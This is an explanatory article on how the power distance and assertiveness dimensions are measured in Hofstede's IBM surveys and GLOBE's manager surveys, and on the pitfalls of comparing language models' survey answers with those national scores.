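# Power distance and assertiveness in language model outputs, compared with survey data

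## What are power distance and assertiveness, and how are people surveyed on them?

Power distance and assertiveness are two dimensions researchers use to compare national cultures. Power distance is how far members of a society expect and accept that power is shared unequally. Assertiveness is how far people in a society are, or should be, forceful, dominant and tough with others. Social scientists have surveyed people on both in dozens of countries. In the past few years, other researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same questions and compared the answers with the human scores.

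Suppose a junior engineer checks her department head's roof design before it goes to the builder, and finds that he used the wrong figure for the weight of snow. Power distance concerns whether someone of her rank should correct him at all. In some workplaces everyone, including the department head, would expect her to speak up. In others she would consider the design his to judge, and her colleagues would think it improper for someone so junior to object. Assertiveness concerns how forcefully she objects. She could mention the figure once, as a question, and drop it when he dismisses her, or she could tell him he is wrong, hold her ground and refuse to sign. She would face the same choice about how forceful to be if a colleague of her own rank had made the mistake.

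Power distance and assertiveness need not go together. One office might want juniors to question their seniors, but gently. In another, people might be tough with their equals, harsh with their juniors and silent towards their seniors.

The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede made power distance a standard term with his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, defines it as the extent to which the less powerful members of institutions and organizations "expect and accept that power is distributed unequally". GLOBE, a research program on leadership and culture that Robert House founded in 1991, kept the term but changed the wording of the definition. The GLOBE Project's *GLOBE Culture Dimensions, Definitions, and Scale Items* defines power distance as the extent to which a community "accepts and endorses authority, power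 differences, and status privileges". Endorsing goes further than expecting, since an engineer may expect her boss to have privileges without approving of them. The same document defines assertiveness as how "assertive, confrontational, and aggressive" people are, and should be, towards one another.

### What assertiveness is not

GLOBE's definition of assertiveness doesn't cover confidence or directness, though "assertive" can suggest both in everyday speech. Confidence is how sure a person is of being right, and the engineer may be certain about the snow load and still say nothing. Directness is how plainly a person words a message, and "this figure is wrong" is direct even if she says it quietly and gives way a moment later. The GLOBE Project's *Research Survey* (2006), the questionnaire given to respondents, includes both ideas in a separate section on what makes an outstanding leader.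 In that section, "positive" means optimistic and confident, and "non-explicit" means communicating subtly, by metaphor or example. Neither counts towards a society's assertiveness score. Likewise, an unhedged answer from a language model is evidence of confidence, or of a confident style, and not of assertiveness in GLOBE's sense.

Hofstede's masculinity is harder to separate from assertiveness, which is part of its definition. In a masculine society, as Hofstede describes it, people expect men to be tough and assertive and to care about material success, and women to be modest and tender and to care more about the quality of life. In a feminine society, both are expected to be modest and tender. The dimension therefore combines how tough people should be with how much men and women should differ. GLOBE's designers split it into two dimensions, assertiveness and gender egalitarianism, which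 is how far a society minimizes inequality between men and women.

In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) compared his masculinity index (MAS) with GLOBE's scores across 48 countries. MAS had a correlation of 0.30 with how assertive managers said their society was, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding how assertive they said it should be gave a combined correlation of 0.43. Squaring that figure gives about 0.18, so GLOBE's assertiveness scores account for less than a fifth of the differences between countries on MAS. A study that reports a language model's MAS score has therefore measured something only loosely related to assertiveness.

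### Who answered the surveys

Hofstede's data came from an opinion survey he ran at IBM, which he joined in 1965 as a manager of personnel research. According to the online exhibition about his career, the survey collected more than 100,000 questionnaires from over 70 national subsidiaries. The answers date from 1967 to 1973. To compare countries, he used employees in seven occupations, two managerial and five non-managerial, so that the company and the kind of job stayed the same while nationality varied. The 1980 book covered 40 countries, and later editions covered 53 countries and regions. Some of the samples were small, and the published scores for the Arabic-speaking region rest on 141 people from seven countries.

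Hofstede built the first power distance index (PDI) from three questions: which decision-making style employees preferred in a boss, which style they saw in their actual boss, and how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. He chose these questions because their country averages were correlated. The answers of individuals were not correlated, so an employee who preferred a commanding boss was no more likely than other employees to report fear. His indices therefore describe countries, and a single person or chatbot does not have a PDI in the sense that a country does.

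A generation later, between 1994 and 1997, some 170 volunteer collaborators on the GLOBE project surveyed about 17,000 managers across 62 societies. The managers worked in 951 local organizations in food processing, financial services or telecommunications. The GLOBE Project's *An overview of the 2004 study* describes them as middle managers. The results appeared in 2004 as scores from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions. Half of the managers answered about their society and half about their organization, so on average slightly fewer than 140 people per society answered the societal questions.

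GLOBE surveyed only managers, which matters for power distance. Hofstede objected that this is like judging a product by asking its producer, and recalled that bosses and subordinates at IBM had described the bosses' leadership very differently. In the roof example, GLOBE would have surveyed the department head, while Hofstede's samples would have included the engineer. However, Hofstede's respondents all worked for one American multinational, while GLOBE's worked for local firms.

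### How GLOBE scores an answer

A GLOBE item is a line of seven numbers with a phrase at each end, and the respondent circles one number. One section has 39 items about society as it is, and a later section has 39 about society as it should be. Five items make up the "as is" score for power distance. One of them reads "In this society, followers are expected to", with "obey their leaders without question" at 1 and "question their leaders when in disagreement" at 7. Another reads "In this society, power is", with "concentrated at the top" at 1 and "shared throughout the society" at 7.

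On both of these a low number means more power distance. They are reverse-scored items, and the researcher has to flip the answers before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 7 the flipped value is 8 minus the answer, so 1 becomes 7, 2 becomes 6, and 4 stays where it is. Only one of the five items runs the other way: it concerns whether a person's influence comes from ability (1) or from the authority of a position (7), and it needs no flipping. Here is how an imaginary manager from a fairly hierarchical society might answer:

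| "As is" item for power distance | 1 means | 7 means | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of a person's influence | Ability and contribution | Authority of position | 6 | 6 |
| What followers should do, by common expectation | Obey without question | Question leaders when in disagreement | 2 | 6 |
| What people in power try to do | Increase social distance | Decrease social distance | 3 | 5 |
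| Rank and position have special privileges | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | 1 | 7 |
| Where power lies | At the top | Throughout society | 2 | 6 |

The five scores average 6.0. The raw answers average 2.8, which would make the same manager's society look egalitarian.

The assertiveness scale is shorter, and all of its items need flipping. The three "as is" items begin "In this society, people are generally" and offer the pairs "assertive" and "non-assertive", "dominant" and "non-dominant", and "tough" and "tender", with the forceful word at 1. Answers of 2, 3 and 3 become 6, 5 and 5, an average of 5.33. A researcher who forgot to flip them would report 2.67 and could not detect the mistake from the number alone, because 2.67 is a plausible score for a gentle society.

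The "should be" scale also replaces "assertive" with "aggressive", though it keeps "dominant" and "tough". Many people who want their compatriots to stand up for themselves would hesitate to encourage aggression.

Critics have doubted that the managers could answer such questions well. Hofstede thought the items were too abstract and too far from daily work, and that it was naive to expect a first-line manager in a food company to know how his society compares with others. When he re-analysed the country averages for all 78 items, the "as is" items for power distance related to six different factors instead of forming one distinct cluster. Hofstede was defending a rival model, so his criticisms warrant some caution. The GLOBE Project describes several pilot studies and the usual statistical screening of hundreds of candidate items. Still, the engineer's department head could probably say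 what happens when a junior contradicts him more reliably than he could say where power lies in his country.

### Hofstede's questionnaire and its formula

Researchers who test language models more often meet Hofstede's work in the form of a short questionnaire, the Values Survey Module. He issued it so that others could extend his comparison, and revised it several times. The current version is Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), or VSM13. It has 24 questions on values and six on the respondent, it fits on four pages, and anyone may use it for research without asking. Each of the 24 answers is a number from 1 to 5, and four questions feed each of six indices. The one for power distance is

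PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the average answer of a group of people to question 07, and so on. The four questions are these:

- Question 02: how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have a boss one can respect (1 = of utmost importance, 5 = of very little or no importance).
- Question 07: how important it would be for the boss to consult one on decisions about one's own work (same scale).
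- Question 20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher (1 = never, 5 = always).
- Question 23: whether organizations should at all cost avoid giving a subordinate two bosses (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree).

The minus signs reverse the scoring of some items, as flipping does in GLOBE. The index rises when people care little about being consulted (a high m07) and a lot about having a boss they can respect (a low m02). It also rises when they want a single line of command and when they report more fear of contradicting superiors, which is the subject of question 20 and almost exactly the engineer's situation.

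Suppose a group averages 2.4 on question 07, 1.8 on question 02, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.4 on question 23. The difference between the first two averages is 0.6, and 35 times 0.6 is 21. The difference between the last two is 0.8, and 25 times 0.8 is 20. The group's PDI is 41 + C.

C is a constant that the researcher chooses to shift scores towards the range of Hofstede's published scores, which run roughly from 0 to 100. Without it, the formula can give anything from −240 to 240. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) lists PDI scores for nine countries, including 40 for the United States, 35 for Germany, 77 for India and 80 for China. With the same answers, the group in the example scores 41 if C is 0, close to the United States, and 81 if C is 40, close to China.

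The difference between two groups' scores does not depend on C, provided both are scored with the same constant. If a second group gives the same answers except for an average of 1.9 on question 07, its PDI is 23.5 + C, and the gap between the groups is 17.5 points. The index is therefore sensitive, since this half-point change in the average on one question moves it by nearly half the distance between the United States and China. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* reminds readers of the country scores that "the numbers do not really 'mean' anything" and that only the worldwide pattern matters.

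This makes it hard to measure how far a language model is from a given country. Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has published the constants behind the country scores, so the absolute distance between a model's index and a country's is undefined. They compare only pairs of profiles from the same model, so the constants cancel. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, instead chose constants that spread their results over the range from 0 to 100. For PDI this meant C = 15, which would give the example group a score of 56. But a constant fitted this way depends on which models and prompts are in the study, and a different set could move the same model's score nearer to that of the United States or further from it.

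MAS has the same structure: 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C. Its four questions cover the importance of pleasant colleagues (05), recognition for good performance (03), living in a desirable area (08) and chances for promotion (10). A group scores high if recognition and promotion matter more to it than colleagues and surroundings. None of the questions is about being forceful, which partly explains why MAS matches GLOBE's assertiveness only loosely. In Hofstede's published scores, the United States (62) and China (66) are close, and Japan is much higher (95).

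Groups being compared must also be alike in everything but nationality. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu, Ferianc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Italian chef and a Japanese engineer, whose answers cannot be compared because they differ in occupation as well as nationality. Hofstede complained about a study that broke this rule. Its researchers surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in Sharjah and were surprised that the scores did not match those of IBM's Arab employees from around 1970. He replied that a match would have been surprising, because new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the published scores. According to Luther and Brown, the VSM13 manual also requires at least 20 respondents per group and at least ten countries.

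Even the differences may not be reliable in the 2013 version. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) gave its four power distance questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. They checked whether answers to the questions rise and fall together from country to country, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for which 0.70 is the usual minimum. Hofstede's original three questions had scored 0.84. The four new ones scored −0.71, which means that countries scoring high on one question tended to score low on others. The resulting country scores correlated at only 0.17 with the published ones. Of the single questions, only the one about two bosses correlated even moderately with them, at 0.54.

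Hofstede had responded to similar findings about an earlier version by arguing that the samples were badly matched. So Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with a very well-matched group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and alpha was still negative, at −0.34. This looks like a serious problem for the studies of language models. The country scores in use come mainly from the IBM questions, and researchers compare them with models' answers to four different questions, even though people's answers to those four barely reproduce the scores.

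### The World Values Survey

Some studies of language models use a third source, the World Values Survey (WVS), which samples the general adult population rather than only employees. Researchers have carried it out in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries, and planned an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Its best-known product is a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religion plays. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes as how free people are from kinship obligations in planning their lives. The 2023 map includes 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

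The WVS has no scale for power distance or assertiveness. Its closest measure is the first axis, where the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* lists respect for authority and religious belief at the traditional end. A model placed near Sweden on this map may well lean towards low power distance, but the map alone does not establish this, because a country's position on that axis also depends on how religious its people are.

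### How a language model is made

A language model acquires any leanings it has in training. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, computer code) through a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The network tries to predict each next word, and after each attempt the developer changes the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the survey question about subordinates who fear to contradict their boss, it may well continue with the survey's next question. The developer then trains it on example answers, written by people or other models, until it replies like an assistant. In the next stage, preference tuning, the model produces several answers to the same request, raters pick the best one, and the developer adjusts the model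 to make answers of that kind more likely. The raters may be people following the developer's written guidelines or another model applying them. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it now often includes rewards for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

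## Which human answers should a model be compared with?

A researcher has to compare a model's answers with human answers before calling them hierarchical or gentle, and surveys provide several human answers for the same country. GLOBE alone provides two, an "as is" score and a "should be" score, from paired items. Maseland and van Hoorn (2009) reproduce one of the pairs on power distance in *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices*. In the "as is" item, respondents rate whether people in positions of power try to increase (1) or decrease (7) their social distance from less powerful people. In the "should be" item, they rate which of these people in power should try to do.

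The department head from the roof example might circle 2 on the first item because the directors of his firm eat in their own dining room, and 6 on the second because he resents this. Flipping these answers gives him power distance scores of 6 for "as is" and 2 for "should be". GLOBE's researchers call "as is" scores practices and "should be" scores values. A practices score is still only what managers say about their society, and they can be wrong.

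### China and the United States

Shi and Wang (2011), in *Cultural Distance between China and US across GLOBE Model and Hofstede Model*, reproduce GLOBE's scores for the two countries. They also give the average across all the societies and the standard deviation, which measures how far societies typically lie from that average.

| GLOBE score (1 to 7) | China | United States | Average | Standard deviation |
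| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance, "as is" | 5.02 | 4.92 | 5.16 | 0.38 |
| Power distance, "should be" | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| Assertiveness, "as is" | 3.77 | 4.50 | 4.14 | 0.35 |
| Assertiveness, "should be" | 5.52 | 4.36 | 3.80 | 0.62 |

China and the United States have nearly the same power distance in GLOBE's data. Their "as is" scores differ by 0.10, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and managers in both countries wanted a society about two points flatter than the one they described. On Hofstede's index, China scores 80 and the United States 40, a gap of almost two standard deviations. A researcher can therefore use Hofstede's scores to tell which of the two countries a model resembles on power distance, but GLOBE's scores are too close together to help much.

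In every society, managers on average wanted less power distance than they reported. *The Differentiating Characteristics of Societal Cultures* (Baniasadi and Dastmalchian, 2014) gives a range of 3.89 to 5.80 for "as is" scores and 2.04 to 3.65 for "should be" scores. The ranges don't overlap, so even in the society where managers wanted the most power distance, they wanted less than managers reported in the least hierarchical society. (The ranges in Shi and Wang don't overlap either, but are slightly higher, probably because GLOBE had corrected those scores for response bias, such as a habit of circling high numbers.) GLOBE therefore counts power distance among the universally undesirable dimensions. Some societies still want more of it than others. *Confucian Asia*, GLOBE's profile of the group of societies that includes China, reports that the group wants much less power distance than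 it has now, but that the level it wants is still one of the two highest of all the groups.

The pattern is different for assertiveness. Chinese managers described their society as about two standard deviations less assertive than American managers described theirs. But the level of assertiveness they wanted was nearly two standard deviations higher than the level the Americans wanted. The Americans wanted about as much assertiveness as they reported. China's "should be" score of 5.52 is surprisingly high, given that one of the "should be" items is about being aggressive.

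This reversal is part of a wider pattern. Hofstede reports that across GLOBE's societies, the "as is" and "should be" scores had a correlation of −0.43 for power distance and −0.26 for assertiveness. The more hierarchical managers said their society was, the less hierarchy they tended to want, and likewise with assertiveness. Neither correlation is strong, and the two assertiveness scores share only about 7% of their variance. But because both correlations are negative, a researcher who swaps one baseline for the other changes how some countries rank against each other.

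### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on GLOBE's power distance items, after reverse-scored items are flipped. It looks too egalitarian by 0.92 points compared with the American "as is" score, but too hierarchical by 1.12 points compared with the American "should be" score. Similarly, it is 1.02 points below China's "as is" score and 0.99 points above China's "should be" score.

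The choice between "as is" and "should be" scores can even change which country a model is closest to. A model that averages 3.0 on power distance is closer to China than to the United States on the "should be" scores (3.01 against 2.88). It is closer to the United States on the "as is" scores (4.92 against 5.02), but it is about two points from both, so that finding would be worth very little. For assertiveness, a model that scores 4.5 is near both American scores. Compared with the Chinese scores, the same model would be too forceful by 0.73 points on one and too gentle by 1.02 on the other.

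The obvious remedy is to compare a model's answers with human scores from the same kind of item. This works reasonably well for "should be" items, which ask for opinions. The "as is" items are harder to match because they begin "In this society" and a model doesn't live in one. If the researcher names a country, the item tests what the model has learned about that country, and the natural comparison is the country's "as is" score. If the researcher names none, the answer may depend on which society the model takes the question to be about, so a low power distance score could reflect either egalitarian leanings or an answer about a country such as Denmark. Any benchmark that uses GLOBE's country scores, including LLM-GLOBE, has to choose between "as is" and "should be" scores.

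Open scenarios don't fit neatly with either "as is" or "should be" scores. If the junior engineer asks a chatbot whether to correct her department head, good advice depends both on what will happen to her if she does (closer to "as is") and on what she ought to be able to do (closer to "should be"). Advice to raise the matter privately may reflect acceptance of the hierarchy or just caution about her job.

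### The dispute over what the scores mean

Culture researchers have argued for two decades about why the correlations are negative. Most had expected positive correlations, since people who value equality should, over time, build a more equal society. GLOBE found negative correlations on seven of its nine dimensions, and its editors admitted in their 2004 book that they did not know why.

Hofstede blamed the questions, because he thought managers could not describe their society without judging it. He saw their "as is" answers as complaints, shaped by what they thought their society should be. He pointed to the two dimensions where the correlation was positive, gender egalitarianism (0.32) and loyalty to family and other close groups (0.21, too small to be statistically significant). These concern relations between men and women or parents and children, which everyone knows at first hand.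 He argued that managers fell back on ideology when asked about more abstract subjects.

Hofstede also separated what people desire for themselves from what they find desirable for people in general. The two can differ widely. In the IBM data, in countries where employees preferred a more directive boss, they also agreed more often that employees should take a greater part in management's decisions. The junior engineer could want a boss who settles the snow load himself and still believe that workers deserve more say. Hofstede wrote that IBM's questions mostly measured the desired, while GLOBE's "should be" items measured the desirable.

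PDI has a correlation of 0.57 with GLOBE's "as is" score and about zero with its "should be" score, so a study that scores a model on both surveys should look for agreement between PDI and "as is". The near-zero correlation is a slight problem for Hofstede, because PDI and "should be" should correlate negatively if people who prefer directive bosses also express stronger support for equality.

Mansour Javidan, Robert House and three GLOBE colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. They denied that the items were too abstract, defended managers as a valid sample for studying leadership and called Hofstede's re-analysis of their data inappropriate. According to *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2010), Javidan and his colleagues attributed the negative correlations to a kind of deprivation. They argued that societies that already emphasize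 performance a lot want somewhat more emphasis on it, while societies that emphasize it little want a much larger increase.

This alone doesn't explain a negative correlation. Suppose one society is at 3 and wants 5, and another is at 4 and wants 5.5. The first wants the larger increase, as Javidan and colleagues say, but the second still wants the higher level, so the correlation between current and desired levels is positive. For the correlation to be negative, the society with less must want the higher level, as China does with assertiveness.

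Maseland and van Hoorn use diminishing marginal utility to explain why people's answers about what should happen can change even when their values don't. They rewrote the paired items to ask whether people in power try to increase or decrease society's consumption of bread, and which they should do. If a government takes bread away and destroys it, people will say that those in power should provide more. If the same government then floods the country with bread, the same people will ask for less. They like bread as much as before, but each additional loaf is worth less to them because they already have plenty.

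On this account, a "should be" answer is a request for a change from the respondent's current situation, so it reveals little about how much he values equality or toughness in general. Someone who dislikes bread but rarely gets any may want the next loaf as much as a bread lover who has eaten too much. Similarly, two societies with very different values could have the same "should be" score. Maseland and van Hoorn thought that this problem affected Hofstede's surveys as well as GLOBE's. They also thought Hofstede's explanation was inadequate, because if managers exaggerate the contrast between what is and what ought to be, the two scores will differ but need not be negatively correlated across countries.

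As a remedy, they suggested asking respondents to imagine that their society no longer exists and to choose among four others, ranging from very free and very unequal to not at all free and very equal. They conceded that even then people would not entirely forget their present situation. The format looks well suited to language models, which have no present situation of this kind.

Brewer and Venaik disputed the bread argument in *GLOBE practices and values*. They doubted that a law about material goods applies to values, and they observed that hardly any GLOBE item contains the words "more" or "less". Taras and colleagues disagreed, arguing that people also tire of things other than goods, and that a respondent who has to choose between "tough" and "tender" will probably read the question as asking for more or less toughness. But they also listed several rival explanations and regarded the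 question as unresolved. Managers answered the "as is" items first and may have used those answers as a reference point for judging what should be. Or a discontented minority may have pulled the two averages apart by describing a very hierarchical society and demanding a very equal one. In *The GLOBE debate*, Hofstede (2010) complained that several contributors had missed the point, because GLOBE used "values" and "practices" in a different sense from his.

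If Maseland and van Hoorn are even partly right, a match between a model and a "should be" score is hard to interpret. An American manager who gives a "should be" score of 2.88 on power distance would probably rate his actual society near 4.92, and means that it should be much less hierarchical. A model has no such starting point, so its score of 2.88 may match his without meaning the same thing. Similarly, Chinese managers who rate their society at 3.77 on assertiveness and say it should be 5.52 may want it to become more assertive, but might not like a chatbot that is already that assertive.

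A researcher can easily test whether question order affects a model's answers by presenting the "should be" items once alone and once after the "as is" items, then comparing the answers. It is no longer possible to run this test on the managers GLOBE surveyed.

### Whose answers, and how old?

The GLOBE and IBM scores both come from narrow groups of people. A model that matches GLOBE's score for the United States matches the answers of middle managers from three industries in the mid-1990s. Nurses and pensioners, whom neither survey covered, may see authority differently.

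The IBM survey also averaged employees' answers largely about themselves, while GLOBE averaged managers' answers about their society. *When elephants fight, the grass gets trampled* (2006), a commentary on the dispute, argues that these procedures are not equivalent, that each has its own errors and that neither is the single best way to describe a national culture. A language model can produce both kinds of answers, but there is no reason to expect its two sets to agree when people's don't.

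The age of the survey answers also matters, because IBM's are more than fifty years old and GLOBE's are about thirty. *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* uses World Values Survey data to rebuild Hofstede's dimensions and compare two birth cohorts, groups of people born in different periods. On average, power distance was lower in contemporary societies than in past ones, but countries moved in the same direction and roughly kept their order. A model that scores below a country's published PDI may therefore be no more egalitarian than the people who live there now. Because the order of countries has changed little, it is safer to use than any one country's score.

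An average can also hide differences between people. If everyone in a society circles 5, the mean is 5, but it is also 5 if half circle 3 and half circle 7. A model that always answers 5 would match the mean of both societies but resemble nobody in the second. A country's mean is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user thinks, which matters for anyone who wants a chatbot to suit its users. *Are societal level values still relevant measures* (2024), which draws on 11,780 people in 51 societies, concludes that studies of what work values predict are most relevant at the level of individuals. Comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers would be fairer, but the published country scores don't allow it because they are single numbers.

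### Two scores for Saudi Arabia

The choice of reference scores can change the conclusion, most clearly for Saudi Arabia. Asseri and Asseri list two PDI scores for the country from different sources, 95 and 72. The United States scores 40, so the gap between the countries is either 55 or 32 points. When they had a model answer in English as Saudi and then as American personas, its PDI differed by 36.8 points. The model therefore produced about two thirds of the larger gap, but slightly more than the smaller one. The two sources also disagree about masculinity, with one giving Saudi Arabia a MAS of 60, close to the United States' 62, and the other giving it 43.

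Of the two PDI scores, only the 95 was published under Hofstede's name, and its origin is hard to trace. *Reclaiming the heterogeneity of the Arab States* (Almutairi, Heller and Yen, 2021) reports that IBM erased the raw answers of its 141 Arab respondents, leaving only figures for the whole region. A separate Saudi score must therefore have another source, and Asseri and Asseri note that the published scores come partly from later extensions or estimates.

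The Saudi score of 72 comes from Almutairi and colleagues, who distributed 200 copies of VSM13 in each of the same seven countries, in an Arabic translation that Hofstede checked. Their sample is newer and larger, and their method is documented. But the American score of 40 comes from Hofstede's published scores, which are based on different respondents, different questions and possibly a different constant. Some unknown part of the 32-point gap may therefore reflect how the researchers scored the answers rather than any difference between Saudis and Americans.

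Studies of language models already use different Saudi scores. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) takes its scores from Almutairi and colleagues, while Asseri and Asseri use the 95 as their main reference and the 72 as an alternative. Two papers could therefore test the same model on the same questions and reach different conclusions about how well it represents Saudi Arabia. A reference to "Hofstede's score" also needs a date, because at least some of the scores appear to have changed. The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*, which publishes the scores online, has a separate legacy page for "older scores".

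### Newer GLOBE data

GLOBE has continued to collect data, mostly about leadership. A 2014 book covers more than 1,000 chief executives and over 6,000 top-level managers in 24 countries. The latest round, reported in *The New GLOBE Project Integrative Model of Outstanding Leadership* (Cotton, Javidan and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 44,971 managers and professionals in 134 societies, more than twice as many societies as the original study, using questionnaires in 60 languages.

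The article scores each society on eight dimensions of leadership, six desirable and two undesirable, but power distance and assertiveness are not among them. The new scores could help with related questions, such as whether a model describes a good boss the way people in a given country do. Researchers who want GLOBE's country scores for power distance and assertiveness still have to use managers' answers from 1994 to 1997.

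## How is a model surveyed, and how stable are its answers?

To compare a model with a country, a researcher turns the model's answers into a score and then measures how far that score is from the country's. Choices at either step can change the result.

### Four ways to question a model

The simplest method is to give the model closed items from a human questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, in which the model reads a short description of a person and must answer "How much like you is this person?" with only one of six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". A careful researcher repeats each item in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and averages the answers. After flipping the reverse-scored items, the researcher averages all the items into a scale score, as GLOBE did with its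 managers' answers. This method is the closest to the human survey, but the answers may depend on the layout of the options, and some models refuse to answer or stay near the middle of the scale.

A second method makes the model choose between two defensible actions. An item based on the roof example might ask whether the junior engineer should leave the snow load to her department head's judgment or challenge his figure at the design meeting. The score is the share of choices on one side, so a model that picks the egalitarian action in 140 of 200 scenarios scores 0.70. The score doesn't show how strong each preference is, because a model that always slightly favors speaking up could score 1.0, as could one that overwhelmingly prefers it.

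*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses this format, which it takes from CDEval, an earlier test of Hofstede's dimensions. Its 224 scenarios cover two axes from the World Values Survey tradition, sacred to secular and obedient to emancipative. There is one scenario for every combination of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles for the model and eight facets of values. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. The facets include defiance, equality and voice, so the test relates to power distance but doesn't measure it directly. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times.

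In an open scenario, the model answers in its own words, for example by writing the engineer a paragraph of advice. People or another model then score the text, and the researcher averages the scores. This is closest to how people use chatbots, but the result depends on the judge as well as the model. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) ran the same answers through five automatic methods for detecting values such as security or achievement. One method found no values in nearly half of the answers, while the other four found at least one in over 96% of them. Three human annotators who labelled 200 of the answers also disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

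The fourth method skips the written answer. Before a model produces a word, it computes a raw score for every word it could produce, and a researcher with access to these scores can read off how strongly it favours each option. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, did this with workplace, family and legal dilemmas. One asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. If the letter for the secular option has the raw score a and the letter for the traditional option has the raw score b, the model's secular score on that dilemma is

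P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With a = 2 and b = 1, P is 0.73. If the model always gave its more probable letter, the same dilemma would count as 1. The researcher averages P over many dilemmas, so a slight preference counts differently from a strong one. To check whether the dilemmas measured what the survey measures, Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. People's direct answers were significantly related to their choices in the matching dilemmas for only six of the ten survey questions, so changing the format can change what a question measures, even for people.

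Commercial providers rarely reveal these option probabilities. Even when they are available, the most probable first word often differs from the answer the model then writes, as both *Survey Response Generation* (2025) and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) report from earlier work. For example, a model whose first word would probably be "A" may answer "B" if it can write a paragraph of considerations first.

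Some researchers train a simple classifier to predict a model's choice from the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. High accuracy can be misleading when the model makes one choice much more often than the other. Didenko and colleagues reached 96.7% for one model on one axis, but always guessing that model's more common choice would have reached 90%. Chetvergov and colleagues could predict answers better from the internal numbers after the model had answered than before, which is unsurprising because by then those numbers contain the answer.

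### Measuring the distance to a country

On a single dimension, researchers can use the absolute error, which is the difference between the model's score and the survey score, ignoring the sign. For example, a model that scores 4.5 on assertiveness has an absolute error of 0.14 relative to the American "should be" score of 4.36.

Researchers usually measure distance across several dimensions at once with Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points. They square the difference on each dimension, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on power distance and 4.5 on assertiveness. GLOBE's "should be" scores are 2.88 and 4.36 for the United States and 3.01 and 5.52 for China, so the model is much closer to the United States than to China.

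Suppose a second model has the same leanings but uses the scale differently, so both of its scores are one point higher. This would happen if all the items were reverse-scored and the second model chose numbers one point lower.

| | Power distance | Assertiveness | Distance to United States | Distance to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| Second model | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.60 | 0.99 |

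The nearest country is the United States for the first model and China for the second, though the models differ only in which part of the scale they use. The second model isn't really close to either country. It is more than five times as far from China as the first model is from the United States, and a study that named only the nearest country would leave this out.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using a distance that accounts for the spread of answers as well as their average. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

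The third measure is correlation across countries. The researcher uses country prompts to get a score for each of many countries, then checks whether these scores rise and fall with the human ones. A uniform shift in the model's scores doesn't change the correlation, but correlation also misses errors that matter. If three countries score 3, 4 and 5 and the model gives them 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average absolute error is a full point and the model has halved the differences between the countries. Correlation also can't be used for a model's default answers, because they give only one score per dimension.

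### Order, labels and wording

Changing the order of the options shifts people's survey answers a little, but it can shift models' answers a lot. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that all the models it tested markedly favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", and that this bias was strongest in the smallest models. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that when researchers correct for the effects of order and labels, the answers move towards a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. On GLOBE's scale from 1 to 7, uniform answers average 4.0, which a researcher could easily mistake for a moderate opinion.

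*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for five response biases known from surveys of people. No model reproduced all five, and every model also changed its answers in response to changes to the questions that don't affect people's answers.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the format by reversing the direction of the options and by asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two researchers using different formats could therefore have placed the same model near different countries.

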